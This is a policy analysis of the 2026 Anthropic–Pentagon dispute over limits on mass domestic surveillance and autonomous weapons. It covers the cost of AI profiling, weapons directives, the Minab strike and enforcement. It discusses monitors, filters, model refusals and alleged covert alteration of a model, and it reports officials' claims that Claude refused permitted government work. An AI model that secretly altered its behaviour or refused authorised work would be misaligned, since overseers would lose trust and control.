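- A phone tracked as closely as the one in *Chatrie* produces 720 location readings a day. Ordinary software boils these down to 10 stops, such as a home, an office or a clinic.
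- Each person also leaves 40 other records a day, such as purchases, posts and websites visited. That makes 50 records a day, or 18,250 a year.
- Each record takes up 30 tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge for their models, so a person's year comes to 547,500 tokens.
- The model costs $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million it writes. It writes 10,000 tokens of notes and conclusions about each person.
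- A human analyst needs five seconds per record, works 1,800 hours a year and costs $75 an hour including overheads.

| | Model | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| One person | $1.79 | 25 hours, costing $1,900 |
| One million people | $1.8 million | 25 million hours, costing $1.9 billion |
| Analysts needed to finish in a year | None for the first reading | About 14,100 |

On these assumptions the model is about a thousand times cheaper. Even if the model cost ten times as much and the analysts skimmed each record in one second, the analysts would still cost about twenty times as much as the model, $380 million compared with $18 million.

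The estimate leaves out the cost of the data, secure computers and the engineers who would link each record to the right person. Any of these might cost more than the model. It also leaves out checking by analysts, which an agency in a hurry would be tempted to skip. If the model flagged 1 per cent of the million people and analysts read those 10,000 people's records in full, the checking would cost $19 million, more than ten times the original estimate.

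The comparison is also a little unfair, since no agency would have paid people to read all those records. Analysts searched databases for people they already had some reason to suspect, and everyone else's records went unread. But agencies have tried to keep files on large numbers of Americans by hand. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor and infiltrate protest and civil rights groups, and it kept files on at least 100,000 people. At that rate, a million files would take 15,000 agents. This is close to the figure in the table mostly by coincidence, because the Army's agents did far more than read, but it gives an idea of how large an organisation such a programme used to require.

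### What "mass" and "domestic" leave out

Anthropic's limit is most useful where the law is weakest, but a good deal of surveillance falls outside it. The table applies the limit to several activities, using the ordinary meaning of its words because Anthropic has not published a definition.

| Activity | Existing law | Anthropic's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping Americans' calls in bulk inside the country | Unlawful without individual warrants | Prohibits it, but so does the law |
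| Buying a city's location histories and profiling the owners | Lawful, in the agencies' view | Probably prohibits it |
| Following one resident through purchased data | Lawful, in the agencies' view | Probably permits it |
| Searching Section 702 data for one American's messages | Lawful under court-approved rules, though one court required a warrant | Probably permits it |
| Recording a foreign country's phone calls in bulk | Permitted by Executive Order 12333 | Permits it |

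The limit adds the most in the second row, and Anthropic seems to have had this case in mind. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), Anthropic wanted to stop the military from using Claude to spy on Americans, particularly by analysing their location records. Even here, the Pentagon could argue that the limit does not apply, because the Pentagon does not regard large purchases of data as mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI says its own Pentagon agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but that ban has the same problem of definition.

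#### How many people is "mass"?

The phrase "mass surveillance" does not specify how many people an agency must follow. An agency that follows one person is not conducting mass surveillance, and presumably neither is one that follows twenty, but an agency that followed 500 could describe its work as 500 separate investigations.

AI makes it harder to distinguish mass surveillance from targeted surveillance, because a model may read about many people to report on a few. Suppose an agency buys records on a million people and has a model go through them and return the names of the 40 most likely to organise a protest. The agency could call this targeted because its staff looked at only 40 people. Anthropic would probably call it mass surveillance because the model read a million people's records. A contract could settle the matter by counting everyone whose records the model reads, but that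 would also rule out some harmless statistics unless the contract exempted them.

#### Who is "domestic"?

A test based on where people are covers different people from one based on their legal status. A Brazilian student in Boston is in the United States but is normally not a US person, while an American living in Berlin is a US person abroad. Section 702 bars targeting either of them, but a contract that says only "domestic" might protect either or both.

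Neither test covers foreigners abroad. Anthropic left them out deliberately, since Amodei supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, objects to protecting only Americans and wants international rules against AI-powered mass surveillance. A US defence contract is unlikely to produce such rules, but the objection is fair if the wrong lies in compiling a full picture of somebody's life, because that is just as intrusive when the person lives outside the US.

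The government can also relabel a domestic matter as foreign, as the FBI might do with its contractor's monitoring. The Trump administration has designated some foreign groups as terrorist organisations, and Just Security warns that this creates opportunities to investigate Americans with even slight connections to those groups.

#### Data collected incidentally

The same problem arises with Americans' messages in foreign intelligence databases. EPIC notes with some irony a New Yorker report that Anthropic was willing to let the government use its models on Section 702 data. That data includes the contents of Americans' emails and calls, which are often more revealing than location histories bought from a broker. So Anthropic's limit could stop the Pentagon from using weather-app data to profile a million Americans, but still let it search the emails that some of them sent abroad.

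These gaps also support the Pentagon's case. An officer who cannot tell whether a project counts as "mass" or "domestic" has to ask a lawyer or Anthropic, or drop the idea. The department has good reason to dislike a vague term whose meaning a supplier might dispute during an operation. A tighter definition would have helped both sides, though it would not have settled who had the authority to apply it.

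### Leaving the gap to Congress

The strongest reply to Anthropic is that the law has gaps but a supplier should not be the one to fill them. Michael told Pirate Wires that the Pentagon already worked under a great many restrictions and safety tests, from its own bureaucracy and from outside regulators. Michael Horowitz, who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, also thought the department had enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a vacuum. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), he said the dispute was more about personalities and politics than real disagreements over policy.

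Some people who share Anthropic's worry about surveillance want the limits to come from outside AI companies. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that durable limits need democratic institutions, because a company's ethics can change with its commercial interests. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wants the law to stop agencies from buying data in bulk from brokers, which would bind every agency and AI developer, while Anthropic's contract covers only Claude.

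Amodei largely agrees. He has said that fixing the law is a job for Congress, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), and he defends the company's limit as a stopgap until the law catches up with the technology. The strength of that defence depends on how one interprets Congress's failure to act. The House passed a bill in 2024 to restrict government purchases of personal data, but the Senate never took it up. The Pentagon can reasonably say that Congress knows about the purchases and has chosen not to ban them. But Congress has not ordered the Pentagon to profile Americans either, so a company that declines to help with profiling is not overruling Congress.

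Existing oversight is also uneven. Section 702 surveillance is subject to court review, audits and reports to Congress, but surveillance under Executive Order 12333 and the government's use of purchased data get much less oversight. A contract term is most valuable where nobody outside the executive branch checks what the government does.

A contractual limit on surveillance may have some value even where the law is clear. Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, argues in Verdict that mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment but that Anthropic still had sound reasons to want an explicit term. Scott Alexander supports such a term in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* because he does not expect this Pentagon to obey the law. Anthropic could in theory wait for an illegal request and challenge it in court, but the work would probably be so secret that the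 company could not mention it. Alexander admits that secrecy would make it just as hard to sue over a broken contract. He thinks Anthropic would most likely refuse the request, and that the Pentagon would have trouble suing the company.

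## What the limit on autonomous weapons covers

Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons mostly because it considers current models too unreliable for them, so its objection should weaken as models improve. Amodei accepts that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", which makes this limit provisional, at least in theory. By contrast, Anthropic objects to mass domestic surveillance on principle, and better models would strengthen that objection.

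### The reliability argument

In February 2026 Amodei argued that the most capable AI models were not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He said Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops or civilians. In a CBS interview quoted in the newsletter Natural 20, he said the lack of a soldier's judgment could lead to errors such as friendly fire or the shooting of a civilian. He also thought these weapons needed oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but he said the Pentagon did not accept.

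Amodei's statement does not specify how reliable a model would have to be, who would test it or which guardrails would be enough. The Pentagon therefore could not tell when the limit would end, and Anthropic would largely have made that decision. A provisional limit would have been easier to accept if it had included an agreed test.

Outsiders cannot easily check the claim about reliability. As far as the public knew in April 2026, the Pentagon had not put Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Some evidence from other tasks supports Amodei. Researchers have found overconfidence in language models, which would be dangerous in a weapon because it would seldom request help from its operator. But answering questions is very different from identifying tanks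 on a video feed. Developers also release stronger models every few months, so a judgment from February 2026 can quickly become outdated.

The best counterargument is that human soldiers make mistakes too, so an imperfect model could still do better than a tired soldier. In a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government argued that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

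Weapons that pick their own targets are not new either. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. But telling a fighter from a civilian is much harder than identifying a radar emitter, which gives off a distinctive signal. Amodei's argument is about general-purpose models and does not rule out simpler automatic weapons.

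### Partly and fully autonomous weapons

Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and attacking targets. He supports partially autonomous weapons, such as those now used in Ukraine.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, so it has a human "in the loop". An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that a human "on the loop" watches and can stop an attack.

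Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025 was semi-autonomous in this sense. Operators chose the final target groups, but the drones could detonate by themselves and adjust their flight if they lost the radio signal. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

The two sets of definitions differ on supervised weapons. Suppose a ship's defence system automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch the system off. Under the directive, this is an autonomous weapon. Under Amodei's definition, it probably isn't a fully autonomous one, because the sailor is not out of the loop entirely. But if 30 missiles arrive at once, the sailor takes no real part in choosing which to shoot at.

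Just Security gives another hard case. Aerial reconnaissance spots a particular formation of enemy tanks, which the directive would treat as a specific target group. Twenty minutes later, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones have to search for them one by one. Although a human chose the formation, the drones now determine which tanks belonged to it.

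Whether the limit covers a weapon can also depend on how soldiers use it. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to complete a whole mission with an operator supervising, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. A military could turn such a drone into a fully autonomous weapon by no longer requiring that approval.

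### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them. The Pentagon kept this wording when it revised the directive in 2023, according to an annotated edition from the think tank CNAS (2023). Horowitz, who presented the revision, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

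The phrase allows attacks that no human has individually approved. The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can exercise the required judgment by assessing the area and deciding to launch a weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

The directive relies mainly on testing and review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops use them. The reviewers check that the weapon works under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it, and that lawyers have examined it. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for input.

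Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, as long as they fire at objects rather than people. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, but the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

The directive's goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It expressly does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. Amodei would presumably accept such a standard too, since no weapon is perfectly reliable, and the disagreement is over who decides what is acceptable.

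Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The directive also exempts autonomous cyber weapons.

These rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June and to review it every year. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a hurried update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what the Pentagon would do if it shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. That office would help establish whether a model was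 reliable enough to control a weapon.

### Why the Pentagon refused the limit

The Pentagon says it does not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but it will not accept a contract term forbidding them. Anthropic's limit goes further than the Pentagon's position, because it would also prohibit some weapons that involve a human. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any tank in a valley is involved, and has arguably exercised the judgment that the directive requires, but Anthropic's limit would prohibit the drone because it selects its own targets.

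The Pentagon also has reason to resist a limit written into a contract. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs permission to fire is then useless. If fully autonomous weapons became necessary, the defense secretary could revise a directive on his own authority but would need Anthropic's agreement to change a contract. The White House memorandum later made this objection into policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend.

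Demand for such weapons is likely to grow. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, and wants it operating by October 2027. One person cannot pilot hundreds of cheap drones at once, and the simplest solution is to let the drones do more by themselves. The new command does not prove that the Pentagon wants weapons with no human in the loop, however, because many drones have a human pilot or an operator who chooses the targets.

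### The wider ban on weapons work

Anthropic's public policy bans nearly all weapons work, from design to targeting software, however much control a human keeps.

Anthropic has not published its terms with the Pentagon, but Amodei's account of how the military uses Claude gives a fair idea of which restrictions it relaxed. He listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, much of which the public policy would prohibit. Anthropic must also have relaxed the ban on targeting software, because Amodei later said that Claude's use in a targeting system complied with the company's policies.

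It is less clear when Anthropic relaxed that ban. On 21 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company also prohibited "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, and that direct involvement in gunfire during the Venezuela operation would probably have broken its terms. Five days later, Amodei referred to the "expansive terms we have proposed". Anthropic may have offered to give up its broader restrictions during the negotiations, in which case the two limits were only the restrictions it still insisted on at the end. It is also possible that Fortune was describing Anthropic's public policy.

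It is also uncertain whether the Pentagon's contractors could use Claude to design an ordinary missile. Amodei did not mention weapons design, but he insisted on only two exceptions, which implies that he would have allowed it.

The table compares the 2023 directive, the limit as Amodei described it and the public policy.

| Use of a model | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's limit | Public policy |
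|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing targets for an officer to approve | Probably does not apply, because the software is not itself a weapon | Permits it | Prohibits it |
| Guiding a drone to a target that an operator chose | Permits it without senior review | Permits it | Prohibits it |
| Shooting down missiles while a sailor supervises | Permits it without senior review | Unclear | Prohibits it |
| Searching an area and attacking any tank found there | Permits it after senior review or with a waiver | Prohibits it | Prohibits it |
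| Attacking an enemy's computers without supervision | Does not apply | Unclear | Prohibits it |

### The Minab school strike

A missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American attack on the country. It killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children, according to Amnesty International. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk.

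US Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets. Maven used Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and match weapons to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Claude also helped with intelligence assessments and simulated battles.

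Nobody has shown that Claude contributed to the strike on the school. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data, according to a New York Times report cited in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*. The school was on the same block as buildings used by Iran's Revolutionary Guards navy. A guest on the radio programme Science Friday said US officials thought it unlikely that AI was to blame.

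In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what part Claude had played. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said that this use of Claude did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. He thought this principle had been followed.

The Next Web objects that Amodei could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. That slightly overstates the problem, because if officers had to approve every strike in Maven, the principle would hold whatever Claude had contributed. But Amodei would have had to rely on the military's assurance that this approval was required.

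His answer shows how narrow the limit is. It would permit a strike even if Claude found the building, identified it as a military headquarters, put it at the top of the list and recommended a missile, as long as an officer approved the strike. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warns that approval could become a "rubber stamp" as targeting speeds up. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, fears that the military will make more decisions instead of better ones.

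Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If an officer spent half an hour reviewing each one, it would take about 42 officers working 12-hour shifts. At two minutes each, three officers could do it. The limit, as Amodei described it, permits either review time. The number of strikes is not enough to determine which is closer to what happened, because planners could have reviewed many of the targets before the war began.

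Anthropic's public policy is stricter about bank loans. If a bank uses Claude to recommend whether to grant a loan, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation and have the authority to change it. Anthropic could have asked the Pentagon for the same standard, and its unpublished terms may contain one. Even that standard might not have saved the school, because an officer who carefully checked the target against the same outdated data could have approved it.

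## How a limit is enforced inside government systems

Amodei relied on the military's word when he said that a human makes the final decision on every strike. Anthropic cannot watch what the Pentagon does with Claude, so it depends on the military in the same way for both of its retained limits. It has several other ways to enforce a limit, including contract terms and model training, but most of them are much weaker on a classified network than in an ordinary office.

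### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic's part in a Pentagon deployment largely ends when it delivers the model. Once it has handed Claude to the department or a main contractor, it cannot access the model or read military users' prompts, according to undisputed evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California. AIChief describes the contractor's system as "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to outside networks.

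Claude Gov includes a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but the monitor cannot block a prompt or change the model's answer. Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon or its contractor presumably can, and a conscientious supervisor might use them to find misuse.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to refuse some requests | Does the same, but the model refuses less often |
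| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see |
| Blocking | Possible in some cases | Not possible |
| Usage policy | The public rules | Looser rules that keep the two limits |

Anthropic would therefore have to learn of a breach from a partner company, a whistleblower or a newspaper. Its Top Secret clearance would not help much, since it allows staff to receive classified information but does not oblige the Pentagon to share any.

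Even the officer responsible for a breach might not notice it. During the negotiations, Anthropic warned that using Claude for mass surveillance could result in "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". If that happened, Anthropic would have no way to alert the officer.

### What the contract can do

Anthropic's power to suspend an agency's access is of little use when the model runs on a network the company cannot reach. If the Pentagon broke one of the limits, Anthropic could complain to the contracting officer, sue or decline to renew the agreement. Claude would keep running in the meantime unless the Pentagon or a contractor removed it.

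A lawsuit would be difficult even without secrecy. Courts usually base damages on what a breach cost the other party, and a forbidden surveillance project would cost Anthropic very little. The people under surveillance would be harmed, but they are not parties to the contract and would probably never find out.

The contract may still change what officials do. A Pentagon lawyer who reviews a new project will probably read the supplier's terms, and most officials would rather not approve a known breach. The Pentagon also spent months trying to remove two limits that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, which suggests it expected them to constrain its work. That evidence isn't conclusive, because the department also objected on principle to a supplier setting its rules.

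Anthropic's strongest remedy is to stop supplying the Pentagon, but threatening to do so works only if the Pentagon needs Claude. For a time it probably did. Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks, and Michael worried early in 2026 that the department had no alternative. By October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar had an obvious interest in playing down disruption to his company's customers, but if he is even roughly right, a threat to withdraw would no longer have much effect.

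Anthropic's leaders also discussed how the Pentagon could get an exception to the limits. According to Michael, they said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. Anthropic may well have meant this as a concession, since a limit with exceptions is more lenient than one without. Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and an officer would understandably not want to call a supplier during an attack. AI News (2026) reports that Anthropic's executives deny wanting a veto over tactical decisions.

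The two sides could have agreed to let a senior Pentagon official grant exceptions and inform Anthropic afterwards. That would have removed the need for the phone call, but it would have let the Pentagon decide when the limits on it applied.

### Terms passed on through contractors

The partner companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon can notice a breach more easily than Anthropic can, because they run the software and deal with its users. But they have a strong reason not to report one, because the Pentagon is their customer.

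The limits are also awkward to enforce legally. Michael referred to the relevant terms as those of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". If the Pentagon broke them, Anthropic's claim might be against the contractor, its business partner, rather than the Pentagon. The Pentagon's preferred clause would have removed the limits for contractors and subcontractors as well, by allowing them to use Claude for "all lawful uses".

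Anthropic has said that every use of Claude must comply with its usage policies and that it works closely with its partners "to ensure compliance", according to Newser. On a classified network, this largely means asking those partners how Claude was used.

### The Venezuela operation

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid. The military used Claude in the operation, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). It accessed the model through Palantir and used it in both the preparations and the raid itself, according to Particle.news' *Reports Say Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude via Palantir in Maduro Capture*. Claude's role is unclear, and neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic confirmed the details when the reports appeared.

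After the raid, someone at Anthropic asked someone at Palantir about it. Accounts of the conversation differ:

- An Anthropic employee asked *how* the military had deployed Claude, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*.
- An Anthropic executive asked *whether* the military had used Claude, a senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).
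- A top Anthropic official questioned how the military had used Claude, and the Palantir executive took this as disapproval, according to a report in The Hill that Fortune cited.
- An Anthropic executive questioned "the propriety" of the use, according to Michael.

A supplier that asks whether or how the military used its product is gathering the information it needs to check compliance, while one that asks whether the military *should* have used it is raising an objection. The US District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the government's record whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law, morality or something else.

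Anthropic called the inquiry routine, according to Fortune (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested to the court that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, although news articles it submitted in the case said it had raised concerns with Palantir. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude. He also said publicly that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

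It isn't clear that the use was a breach. Michael wrote that the contractor's terms "clearly permitted" it, and Amodei's assurance is consistent with that. But Fortune's earlier report suggested that direct involvement in gunfire would probably have broken Anthropic's rules. The D.C. Circuit described the episode as a dispute over whether the contract prohibited the use.

Michael said on the *All-In* podcast that the question alarmed him because he wondered what would happen if, in the next operation like this one, "this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". He took his concern to Hegseth, and said the Pentagon's leaders were startled to realise how much they might depend on one supplier. He later wrote that the question had "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

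This reasoning is partly sound, because a military that relies on a single supplier should plan for losing it, whether or not the supplier asks questions. The inference that a supplier who asks a question might shut off its service is much weaker. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and the question itself suggests that the company could see little of that use.

Some of Michael's fears were more realistic than others. Anthropic could not take Claude Gov down remotely, according to its evidence, and the model's monitor could not block anything. But Claude could still refuse a request, because refusals are part of the model.

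### Filters and refusals

A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. Suppliers like filters because they can stop a forbidden request immediately, without relying on the model's own judgment. But filters sometimes block lawful requests, and such an error during a raid could get soldiers killed. Claude Gov has no filter that can intervene, so Anthropic gave up this means of enforcement and the Pentagon avoided the risk. In an internal memo, Amodei reportedly dismissed the "safety layer", a technical safeguard in OpenAI's Pentagon deal, as "safety theater".

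Claude's refusals come from its training, so they still work on a network with no connection to Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the D.C. Circuit that the company trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for individual privacy and political freedom. The company has also disabled Claude's ability to do some tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons.

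A model with these principles might well refuse an explicit request to build files on a million Americans. But it can judge a request only from the information it has. A request to match two lists of phone locations looks much the same whether the phones belong to enemy soldiers or to people in Ohio, and a model that ranks targets cannot determine whether an officer will check the ranking. This is probably one reason Anthropic cannot enforce the two limits technically, even though it can train Claude's values.

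The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved Anthropic's commercial model, not Claude Gov, which Anthropic built to refuse less often. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over the limits.

The D.C. Circuit wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The refusals at the health agency fit that description, so the court's statement does not by itself show that Claude Gov ever refused a military request. The Pentagon could still reasonably worry that Claude Gov might refuse one, because a model trained to weigh principles against each other is harder to predict than one with a short list of banned tasks.

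### New versions and the "kill switch"

In a memo of 2 March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during an operation.

Ramasamy, who had managed AI deployments for government customers at Amazon Web Services, said Anthropic's staff could not log into a military system to change or disable the model. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'", he wrote in a declaration quoted by AI News.

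Michael had also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. But a deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic has to train a new model, and cannot install it without the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

The government gradually retreated from the claim. In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions. In May, the Pentagon was still arguing that Anthropic might cut off service at any time because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But the government's lawyers in California eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They offered no evidence that Anthropic had such access, so the company won this part of the factual dispute.

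The argument about new versions is better. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new model, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one for long while its adversaries get better ones. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, the D.C. Circuit wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The government's lawyers feared that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. An "any lawful use" clause would not have removed this fear, because a company could sign it and still alter the model.

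Anthropic replied that the Pentagon can test each version before using it. The department and its cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. If a new version refused to help plan air strikes, the testers would probably find out quickly and could keep the old version.

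Testers would be less likely to catch a change that appeared only in rare circumstances. Any developer could hide such a change, though, and the government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than other "black box" models. The government's case against Anthropic in California depended on whether the company could be trusted. But Anthropic had stated its objections openly, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which makes sabotage seem less likely.

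Control over new versions gives Anthropic some power to enforce its limits, but that power works slowly. If the company refused to supply the next model, the Pentagon's existing copy would work as well as before but fall further behind rival models. The Pentagon would like to avoid this dependence. According to *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026), it wants the rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems with or without the contractor's participation. A developer would probably be very reluctant to grant those rights over its most valuable models, because it would lose much of its remaining leverage.

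### Strong enforcement and the customer's trust

Anthropic can neither read the military's prompts nor block those that violate its limits. The Pentagon therefore has less to fear from the company, but it could also break the limits without the company finding out. If Anthropic could do both, the limits would be hard to break, but a sensible commander would hesitate to depend on Claude in battle.

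Anthropic could not enforce very much, but it still faced much of the distrust that strong enforcement would have caused. Asking a partner how the military had used Claude is about the mildest way to check on a customer, but Michael treated it as a sign that the software might stop working.

The dilemma is worse for weapons than for surveillance. A drone can find and attack a target in seconds, so once it is in the air, only a block or a refusal could prevent a forbidden attack. But a mistaken block or refusal would endanger soldiers. A project to profile a city's residents might run for months, long enough for an audit or a withheld upgrade to have some effect, and interrupting it would seldom endanger troops.

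Checks by someone other than Anthropic could ease the problem. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores, and the Pentagon's inspector general or an outside auditor with a security clearance could review them after the fact, with no power to interrupt an operation. This would not require the Pentagon to trust Anthropic or show it any secrets. However, the auditor would need clearer definitions of "mass" and "domestic" than Anthropic has published, and the Pentagon would have to agree to the audits, which it has little reason to do if it rejects the limits themselves.

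## How US officials pressed Anthropic to drop its limits

Anthropic could hardly enforce its limits, but the Trump administration spent about six months trying to remove them. Officials first complained anonymously to a reporter, then made contract demands and threats, and finally ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. The pressure partly worked. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed during the talks to give up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude, keeping only those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

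### Complaints about police work

The first public complaints came from law enforcement rather than the military. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had refused to make an exception to its rules for contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. The contractors wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's rules limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with the model.

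Nearly all of this account comes from two senior officials who would not give their names. They said that in some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work, which left contractors with few alternatives. One said Anthropic was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. The officials also worried that the company enforced its rules selectively, for political reasons, and kept its terms vague so it could interpret them broadly. Anthropic declined to comment.

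The refusals are easy to believe, because Anthropic's public usage policy prohibited this kind of work. The complaint about vague terms was also fair, because Anthropic had not defined "domestic surveillance". But Albergotti gives no example of a rule that Anthropic applied to one customer and waived for another, so only the officials' statements support the accusation of political bias.

The officials relied on publicity, not on any legal power. Albergotti made the best argument for their side in his own commentary, where he argued that an agency that has bought Microsoft Office can use Excel to list missiles or stationery without asking Microsoft's permission. The Pentagon took much the same view of Claude. But Excel cannot read a million people's records and pick out the 40 most likely to organise a protest, and Anthropic's surveillance limit covered that kind of use.

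### The "any lawful use" directive

The Pentagon raised its own objection at about the same time. Emil Michael took over the department's AI work in August 2025 and read its contracts with Anthropic and other developers. He told Pirate Wires that the Biden officials who signed the first Anthropic deals had not been paying attention. The Biden administration brought Claude into government, but the Trump administration signed the $200 million agreement a month before Michael took over.

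Hegseth made the demand for wider terms official on 9 January 2026. His AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026) gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's contracts for AI services. It also required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

A defense secretary can legally decide what terms his department insists on when it buys something. The memo bound Pentagon officials, and a developer that disliked the clause could turn down the work.

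Hegseth also rejected the kind of caution behind Amodei's limit on autonomous weapons. He wrote that the Pentagon had more to fear from moving too slowly than from "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't always do what people intend.

The memo also made the clause part of a political argument that has little to do with a ban on profiling Americans. Hegseth put it under a heading that rejected "utopian idealism", in the same paragraph as an attack on diversity programmes and models with "ideological 'tuning'".

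### Three months of talks

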